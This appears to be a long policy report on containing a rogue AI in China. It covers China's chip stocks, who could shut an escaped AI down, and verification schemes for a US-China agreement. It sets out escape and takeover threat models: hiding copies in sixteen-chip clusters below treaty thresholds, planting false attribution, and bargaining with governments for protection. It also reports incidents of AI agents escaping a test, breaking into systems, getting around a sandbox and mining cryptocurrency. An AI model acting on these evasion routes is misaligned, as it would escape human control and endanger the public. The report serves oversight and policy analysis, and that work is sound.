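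| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 66 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 55 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 34 |

OpenAI alone was therefore using about as much computing power as all the AI chips in mainland China could provide. It used about half of that for research, or roughly 870,000 H100e, which is 48 times the rogue AI's share.

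The gap has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that imply roughly fourfold growth for both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e by the end of the year. China would have roughly 3 million, counting its own production that year and the few imports that got through.

### Enough to do harm, but enough to win?

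A rogue AI needs only one running copy to survive, and the sixteen H100s needed to run it are less than a thousandth of one percent of China's stock. Many kinds of harm depend on what the AI can do, not on how its computing power compares with anyone else's. If it can find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital is in danger even if OpenAI has a hundred times as many chips. It could run 58,000 long tasks at once, enough to look for flaws in many hospitals' software. Better methods would let it do more each year with the same chips. backslashN worries that unmonitored computing power will soon be enough to be dangerous, and may be already.

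A rogue AI attempting rapid self-improvement would be racing developers who are also using AI to speed up their research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. But Anthropic has more than a million H100e, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

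The biggest unknown is how much a shortage of chips would slow a rogue AI's research. If research speed is proportional to computing power, an AI with one forty-eighth of OpenAI's research capacity would need 48 years to make the progress OpenAI makes in one. If speed grows only with the square root of computing power, it would need about seven years. If good ideas matter much more than experiments, it might nearly keep up with OpenAI. The AI would also have to keep acquiring chips, because the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 and a fixed 18,000 H100e would soon be a much smaller share of it.

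Which model escaped also matters. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a rogue AI built on an open model would face defenders with better tools. An escaped internal model could be ahead of most defenders, since only a few companies would have anything as good to use against it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best public one.

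Finally, the defenders' lead in chips helps only if they use those chips. Developers use much of their computing power to serve paying customers, and they may also decide to slow their own research. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that AI companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can monitor and understand their models better. Anthropic has postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and on protecting its weights. A rogue AI wouldn't have to observe such limits, and every month the developers held back would give it time to catch up.

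## Who could shut down a rogue AI running in China, and would they?

Only Chinese authorities and companies could lawfully switch off a rogue AI running in China. They could probably do it within hours once they knew which machines it was using. Whether they would is less certain, and depends on who finds out first, whether they tell anyone, and whether they see the AI as a threat or an asset. Foreign governments acting alone have few options, and most would either miss a hidden AI or risk a war.

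The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the police and the State Council each hold some of China's emergency powers, and no public document seems to name the official who would decide to use them against an AI. Who could act fastest depends on how the AI came to be running in China.

| Case | Who would probably notice first | Who could act within hours | Reason to wait or hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
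| A foreign model spreads onto Chinese machines | Its foreign developer | The data centre's operator, if officials call | To study or copy the model |
| A Chinese model escapes inside its developer | The developer | The developer | To avoid scrutiny and keep training |
| An official body or company knowingly keeps a rogue AI | The keeper | The keeper, or a superior who finds out | The AI is useful |

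### A foreign model on Chinese machines

Here the people who know about the escape are in a different country from those who can shut the AI down. In the earlier Guizhou example, a warning would have to go from the American company to Washington, then to Beijing, and then to the data centre.

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel will help only if the other side answers, and Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk in May that he had very low expectations that either side would call the other as soon as something went wrong.

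American officials would also have a reason to hesitate before reporting where a closed model was running, because they would be telling a rival government where to find its weights. Chinese security officials would probably want those weights. China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Anyone who believes that has reason to study such a model as well as to shut it down.

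Investigators could save the weights and still unplug the servers within the hour, since copying one terabyte to another disk at 2 gigabytes a second takes less than ten minutes. This would stop the running AI but leave a government agency with a copy that it might run later. A better reason to wait is that investigators could watch which other machines the AI contacted and so find more copies, though the AI might notice and move.

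### A Chinese model inside its developer

A company can cut the power to its own cluster without asking anyone, so a rogue AI running there should be the quickest to stop. The hard part is recognising what is happening. When Alibaba's ROME model began mining cryptocurrency, the team first looked for a human attacker, and training continued.

Chinese companies may also know less than American ones about what their models can do. Sheehan says their testing for the most serious risks is far below the level of the US labs, partly because government compliance work leaves less room for voluntary tests. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu of Huawei has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies are debating, and a company that shares his doubt has little reason to test thoroughly for them.

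There are signs that China should take the risk of a rogue AI seriously. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that the UK's AI Security Institute uses for testing, according to The Straits Times. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". In May, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of agents to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

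Stopping the machines wouldn't cost a large company much. At 15 yuan per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost 3.6 million yuan a day, or about $500,000. Reporting the incident could cost far more, because regulators might suspend the company's services and customers might leave. A company that believed it had stopped the escape would be tempted to record it as a configuration error. That would deprive other developers of a useful lesson even if the company was right, and it would delay investigators by days if a copy had got out.

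American companies face the same temptation, and some Chinese researchers have resisted it. Outsiders know about ROME only because the team that trained it published what happened.

### A rogue AI that somebody wants to keep

If a government agency or company knowingly hosts an escaped AI, the AI has an operator again. It is still rogue from its developer's point of view, and the new operator may lose control of it too.

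Someone who kept a rogue AI running might want it to find flaws in foreign software, make money or reveal how its developer trains models. A laboratory could learn a lot at modest risk by running the AI on machines with no outside connection. An agency that wanted to use it against foreign networks would have to connect it to them, which would give it a chance to escape.

The keeper could switch the AI off at any time, and so could the keeper's superiors if they knew about it. Hardly anyone else would notice, because the keeper could list the machines as an ordinary research cluster. Foreign complaints might not help, since the keeper could deny everything and no foreign inspector could check.

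It's hard to predict what China's leaders would do if they found out. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the Communist Party under Xi plans for catastrophic worst cases more than any other regime he can think of. Sheehan added that the Party's fears are mostly about the United States. Fear of the United States might make the leaders want to keep a powerful AI, but fear of disorder might make them want to destroy one they couldn't fully control.

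An American agency that captured a Chinese model would face a similar choice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, considers strategic competition a likely reason for people to risk, or even cause, a loss of control over AI.

### Why a second authority might help

The Chinese state has a great deal of control over the infrastructure an AI would need. State companies run the main telecom networks and the electricity grid, and the large private cloud companies can't easily refuse an order from Beijing. After riots in Urumqi in July 2009, the government cut most of the Xinjiang region off from the internet for about ten months.

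The crackdown on bitcoin mining in 2021 is a closer comparison, because mining also uses racks of power-hungry chips whose owners want to keep them running. That June, officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 mines within days. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from nearly half that spring to zero in July. By September it was back to about a fifth, because some miners were operating in secret. Chinese officials could therefore close known sites quickly but would have trouble finding hidden ones, and sixteen AI chips are much easier to hide than a bitcoin mine.

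Chinese authorities would also have a motive to act. Xi has told Trump that AI must stay under human control, and Thorbecke thinks Xi's interest in keeping order leaves some room for cooperation. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That confidence could lead them to step in quickly, but it could also make them reluctant to admit that they had lost control.

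Another argument is that China would be a second defender. An AI that had deceived or disabled American institutions would still face a government with different staff, software and chips. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times. *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily Online, compared the incident to the film *The Terminator* and credited Chinese-made AI with helping to settle it. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use it without the Chinese government's help. The incident therefore shows the value of having several suppliers of AI rather than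 several authorities.

Whether a second authority helps depends on the task. As a made-up example, suppose each government has an 80 percent chance of success and their failures are independent.

- If one success is enough, as with inventing a tool to detect the AI, the chance is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96 percent.
- If both must succeed, as with removing every copy from both countries, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent.

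Two authorities are therefore more likely than one to find a defence, but less likely to wipe the AI out. Both effects shrink if the governments tend to fail together, for example because they rely on the same open-weight models or their software has the same flaw.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky rejects a similar argument, that a balance of power among many governments and companies with their own AIs would protect everyone. He replies that if the AIs coordinate against humans, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. This is a good reply if Chinese and American AIs would side with each other against their operators. If only one system has gone rogue, other AIs could still help stop it.

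### Why a second authority might get in the way

An American request to shut down a large Chinese cluster would look just like an attempt to slow China down. Beijing has already dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering". Chinese officials would want proof, and the best proof might be logs or model details that an American company wanted to keep secret. In the RAND exercises on rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that identifying who was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response. An AI could make this harder by planting evidence that a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

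Local officials might not report a rogue AI. A city that had spent heavily to attract a data centre would be embarrassed to admit that one was running there. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new virus. The city's mayor later said on state television that local governments needed authorisation to release such information. An escaped AI would be easier to hide than an epidemic, at least at first, because nobody would fall ill. The national computing network gives Beijing only a partial check on local officials, since it doesn't show what the machines are running.

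The AI could also look for protection. Karnofsky imagines AIs setting up an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers without risk of shutdown. They might get one by recruiting people with promises or threats, by faking records to convince a company that its servers were doing normal work, or by making a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today.

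A deal with Beijing would immediately give an AI the protection of a nuclear power, though Karnofsky doesn't single out China. The AI could offer Beijing an American company's research secrets while offering Washington a list of weaknesses in Chinese networks. Each government might be afraid to refuse in case the other accepted. A president or party leader can overrule an agency in their own country that wants such a deal, but no one has authority over both governments.

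Still, an AI that had already turned against one operator would be a poor partner, and the Party has rarely tolerated a rival centre of power at home. If officials physically controlled every machine the AI was using, they could unplug the machines and keep the weights without making a deal. The AI would have real bargaining power only if it had copies elsewhere or knew something that couldn't be found in its weights.

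### Would anyone tolerate a compute haven?

A country could go further and shelter dangerous AI as a matter of policy. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. He argues that a haven wouldn't last, because other states wouldn't export advanced chips to a country that undermined their security and rules. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a haven couldn't rely on a stockpile to keep up with the best AI developers.

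This argument is weaker for China than for a small country that imports all its chips, where it is a good one. Belfield assumed that a domestic chip supply was years or even decades away, but Huawei could have made more than half of its 2026 output even without foreign memory. Old chips are also good enough for an AI whose only goal is to survive. And an embargo takes years to have much effect, whereas an escaped AI might have to be stopped within hours.

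Nothing suggests that China wants to be a haven for AI that nobody controls, but if it became one, its scale would make it hard to close. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to let their chips be tracked. A country with its own chip industry and nuclear weapons could resist all three. He also thinks the release of AI models that can operate on their own would be almost impossible to reverse, whichever country they start in.

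### What the chip's maker can still do

Nvidia has some influence over chips it has sold, because owners need its drivers, software updates and repairs. Withholding these would make a cluster harder to maintain over months or years, but it wouldn't stop the chips from running. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips have no kill switches.

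Belfield describes how future chips could have one. A special processor on the chip would need a cryptographic certificate that an outside party kept renewing, and without it the chip would slow down or stop. He also describes a location check, in which a server sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. A signal takes at least 90 milliseconds to travel through 9,000 kilometres of fibre and back, so a chip in Shanghai couldn't answer quickly enough to appear to be in Frankfurt. The check could help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't reveal that a lawfully exported chip in Shanghai was running a rogue AI. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues put location tracking and hardware-based usage limits in their lowest category of readiness.

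Buyers would also have to accept such chips, and CAC's complaint about the H20 suggests that China wouldn't. No foreign company has any control over Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing could tell Huawei to build a switch into them, but Washington couldn't use it. Chinese-made chips may now make up about two thirds of the country's stock, so even a perfect switch in every Nvidia chip would leave most of China's AI computing power running.

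### What other governments could do alone

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take by itself against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It finds serious problems with all three.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse is strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering China would take nearly 100 explosions. Nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people also need. The explosions would look like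 a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might fire back. Vermeer concludes that cutting the target's power would probably be better where officials know the target.

Another is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks a government could try in three ways:

- **Routing:** The large networks that carry traffic between countries could stop announcing their routes. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once.
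- **Domain names:** Twelve organisations run the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are American. If all twelve shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables:** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, including planned ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain.

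None of these would delete the AI. They would do even less against an AI inside China, where copies could keep running and communicate over domestic networks. Cutting China's international links might slow the AI's spread to other countries, which could help a lot for a few days. But the cut would also make it harder for the two governments to work together, unless they had other ways to talk.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and remove it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. They would need to be as good at breaking into machines as the rogue AI, and giving them more freedom would increase the risk of losing control of them too. Their main advantage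 is that a government could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for chips. If they were released into Chinese networks without permission, they would look like a cyberattack, and Chinese engineers might protect the AI's machines from them.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures. If American officials had the address in Guizhou, their least destructive option would probably be to break into those two servers and erase the weights. That might work against a single copy, but it would alert any others. If Chinese officials discovered the attack, they would also have more reason to doubt the next American warning. Bombing the building would be far more dangerous and no more likely to reach other copies. Vermeer concludes that governments would have to rely on partners in many places to act quickly, and would need to arrange this before a crisis.

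### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another way for rival states to restrain each other, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. The paper argues that rivals would have reason to act whether or not the AI's makers could control it, since a controlled AI could be used against them and one that escaped would endanger everyone.

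MAIM may reduce the chance of an escape by discouraging reckless projects, but it is much less suited to an AI that has already escaped. A threat works when its target is able to comply, and Beijing might be unable to stop copies of a rogue AI scattered across China even if it wanted to. Sabotage also works best against a large training cluster, which is expensive, fixed in place and visible from its power use, unlike the few rented servers a rogue AI might run on.

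The threat makes more sense if an official body is knowingly keeping a rogue AI. Then there is somebody to deter, and the AI may be in one building. But American intelligence would have to find the AI and distinguish it from an ordinary military AI project, which China would defend as its right.

MAIM could also encourage governments to hide accidents. A government that admitted losing control of a model would give its rival a reason to attack its data centres, so it might keep quiet and try to fix the problem alone. Other countries then wouldn't know to look for copies on their own machines.

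## Could an international agreement cover the chips in China?

An agreement could probably cover the large data centres in China, whoever made their chips, if Beijing let foreign inspectors in. Covering the sixteen or so chips that one copy of a leading model needs would be hard. No agreement of either kind is close. In 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither country has promised to declare or limit its chips, or to let anyone inspect them.

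### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

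When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's Foreign Ministry didn't say what it would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks. The first session took place about four months later, in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent used that visit to propose an alert system for AI incidents and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

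Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments published what they had agreed. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), deals with AI in three sentences, just before an item about two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The governments agreed to:

- establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"
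- hold the next exchange in November 2026
- "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"

The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

Neither version obliges a government to report anything. By mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what a government should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover an American model that escaped to Guizhou, if Washington chose to report it. Whether it would cover a Chinese open-weight model that an American company found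 running outside human control is less clear. A useful rule for rogue AI would at least require a call once a developer confirms that its model is running on machines the developer doesn't control.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would also compare how they test advanced models before release. The plan includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

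Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese summary doesn't mention guardrails. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of SI and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

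### Exchange information or set limits?

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow technical work. She suggests comparing safety tests, running exercises on AI accidents, agreeing on terms and keeping a channel open for incidents. She worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. This work requires little trust because neither side has to reveal where its chips are.

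In the Guizhou example, Chinese officials would want proof, which the American company might be reluctant to give. If engineers from both countries had already agreed through technical exchange on what proof was enough, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, officials might act in hours instead of days.

Some Americans also favour narrow talks, but they do so because they expect little from Beijing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and wants Washington to combine a limited dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) also expected the September summit to produce little agreement.

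The case for binding limits is that exchanging warnings and tests isn't enough. A warning comes only after an AI has escaped, and shared tests don't stop anyone from training a model that fails them. Each country also has a reason to keep racing for as long as the other does. A limit would remove that reason, but only if each side could check that the other was obeying it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI is an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Countries would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared, monitored site. The cluster limit makes sense as a way to stop secret training, because sixteen H100s at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed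 would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also end most frontier AI development as it exists today, and Trump says he won't allow that kind of regulation.

Under Belfield's milder proposal, countries would regulate their own leading developers, an international agency would check that they did, and only member countries could import advanced chips. Access to these chips would give most countries a strong incentive to join, but the incentive gets weaker for China as Huawei makes more of its Ascend chips.

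Modest steps can come before binding ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. By 1972, though, each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and AI chips are much harder to count.

### Five ways to check, on three kinds of chip

| Method | Licensed Nvidia | Smuggled Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
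|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | US can compare it with export licences | Owners have reasons to leave chips out | Outsiders have little to compare it with |
| Production records | Show how many Nvidia made and who bought them | Show that chips are missing, but not where they went | Chinese factories hold most of them |
| Power and satellite evidence | Finds large sites | Finds large sites | Finds large sites, slightly more easily |
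| Inspection | Works well | Works if inspectors know the building | Works if inspectors know the building |
| Devices on or beside chips | Possible if buyers accept them | Owners can refuse | Needs Chinese cooperation |

**Inventories and production records.** Beijing could declare smuggled chips without much embarrassment, since selling them doesn't break Chinese law. But a list of serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace the dealers, and buyers who depend on those dealers would want to keep their chips off the list. One solution would be an amnesty for chips already in China, with an international body keeping the serial numbers secret, though Congress might well see that as a reward for smuggling.

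Inspectors would need to count Ascends at the factory. Counting wafers wouldn't be enough, because the number of working chips also depends on the yield. If 40 percent of Huawei's Ascend 950 dies worked in 2026, instead of the 35 percent assumed earlier, the same wafers would produce about 150,000 more chips, or about 75,000 H100e. Inspectors could avoid this problem by counting finished chips at the packaging plants, but only if they knew about every plant.

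Taiwan has part of the record for Huawei's older Ascend chips. TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for them, by Patel and colleagues' count, but the 910Bs and 910Cs that ChinaTalk counted would use only 1.9 million. Packaging failures may explain much of the difference, and some dies may still be in storage. Without Huawei's records, outsiders can't tell how many dies went into uncounted chips.

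**Power and satellites.** A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a substation and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Ascend clusters are a little easier to spot because they use more power for the same amount of computation. But an image doesn't show whose chips are in the building, or whether they are AI chips. Satellites also won't find a cluster of sixteen H100s, which draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as six electric kettles.

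**Inspection.** China already accepts foreign inspectors in one sensitive industry. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections, many of them at commercial chemical plants. AI inspectors could visit declared data centres, pick chips at random and ask to see records of what they had been running. The chance of picking at least one chip that is breaking the rules is:

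chance = 1 − (1 − share of chips inspected)^(number of chips breaking the rules)

If China declared 1.8 million chips and 10,000 of them were secretly training a banned model, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 by checking about 410 chips. If sixteen chips were running a rogue AI, inspectors would have to check about 240,000 for the same chance, and the AI might move during the inspection. They would also have to recognise the AI from the records.

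Beijing would surely want the same access to American data centres, which hold about seven times as much computing power as China's. American companies would then have to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings where they train their best models.

**Devices.** The timing check described in the previous section can show that a chip is in Shanghai rather than Frankfurt, but every unexplained millisecond of delay adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. The check couldn't distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in neighbouring Shenzhen, so it wouldn't show whether the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong had crossed into the mainland. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that lets customers confirm where their newer chips are, but buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to install it.

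Other devices would monitor what the chips do. Training on thousands of chips needs heavy, constant traffic between servers, while running separate copies of a finished model needs little. A sealed box on the network cables could measure that traffic without reading the data, and it would work with Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. Each side could build its own boxes and let the other take samples apart. The boxes would help detect a banned training run, but they couldn't distinguish a rogue AI answering prompts from any other model doing so.

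### Why China distrusts trackers

When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require location checks. Nvidia argued publicly against building backdoors because hackers could use them too.

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, but the report can't have helped Nvidia persuade Chinese officials.

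China also has a military reason to object. Reporting the locations of its AI chips to Washington would give the US a list of targets, and some American strategists openly discuss sabotaging rival AI projects. Reporting to a neutral body instead, or using a device that confirms only that a chip is at a declared site, might reduce this danger, but China would still have to declare the site.

The dispute is mainly about who controls the device. Chinese officials have built a national register of computing power for their own use, so they don't object to monitoring chips as such. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods with the United States, but says China wouldn't accept compliance rules written by Washington alone. A tracker designed in China and open to American examination would have a better chance of being accepted than one built into an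 Nvidia chip.

### A gap of 1.3 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Suppose China joined MIRI's treaty and declared 400,000 H100e of smuggled chips. That declaration could be complete or could omit another 1.2 million H100e. Both possibilities are within the estimated range, so American officials couldn't accept or reject the number on the evidence they have.

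The full gap is enormous next to the treaty's threshold:

1.3 million ÷ 16 ≈ 81,000 clusters

A cluster of 16 H100e is just small enough to be exempt from registration, and 16 H100s are enough to run a one-terabyte model. The gap could therefore hold about 81,000 copies of a leading model, all in exempt clusters. Together the chips would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, only around 0.1% of China's average electricity use.

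Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres with hundreds or thousands of others, where inspectors could find them. They are unlikely to be spread across 81,000 rooms. The gap reflects how little outsiders know, and inspections would shrink it quickly. But even if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of it, the remaining 13,000 H100e could still run about 800 copies.

Measuring clusters in H100 equivalents (H100e) makes the problem worse because the unit ignores memory. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so a cluster of 106 would fall below the threshold despite having enough memory for six copies of the model. A cluster of 32 Huawei Ascend 950PRs would also fall below the threshold, and it could hold four copies. A treaty meant to stop models from being run as well as trained would need to count memory too.

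### Is it getting too late?

Barnett's *The Closing Window* warns that governments may soon lose the ability to set up such checks. Foreign chips are a shrinking share of China's stock, so Nvidia's and TSMC's records cover less of it each year.

Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less useful. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two years to have the same effect. If it falls to a sixth each year, the limit would have to drop below half an H100e after two years. MIRI's draft would restrict some AI research partly for this reason, but checking what researchers are working on is even harder than counting chips.

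Domestic production has an advantage for verification, because inspectors could watch SMIC and the handful of packaging plants that make most Chinese AI chips more easily than a smuggling trade with hundreds of dealers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 using Chinese memory alone, so even if inspectors only began counting chips at the factories then, their count would soon cover a large part of the stock. It would miss chips made earlier, which an escaped AI could still use.

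China may also want checks for its own reasons. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States can lead the world to an effective framework. A verified cap on training would also hold back the United States, which has more chips. Under MIRI's limit, OpenAI couldn't use its lead in chips to train a larger model.

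These are good reasons for China to want checks on American companies, but weaker reasons for it to accept checks at home. Beijing may also want something in return, such as the looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory that it sought in 2025. The United States would then be accepting a larger Chinese stock of chips in exchange for more information about it. That might be worthwhile for containing a rogue AI, since hidden chips are more dangerous than declared ones, but it would be hard to justify to anyone who supports export controls as a way to stay ahead of China.

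The talks are moving much more slowly than chip production. The governments still haven't defined an "incident", while Chinese companies are making AI chips equivalent to more than a million H100s this year, and no foreign inspector is counting them.

If an agreement started late, inspectors could partly make up for the delay by using factory records to check past chip production. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, international inspectors used years of operating records to check how much enriched uranium it had made. But South Africa had already dismantled its bombs and wanted to prove it, whereas China would be sharing the records of an industry it is still trying to expand.
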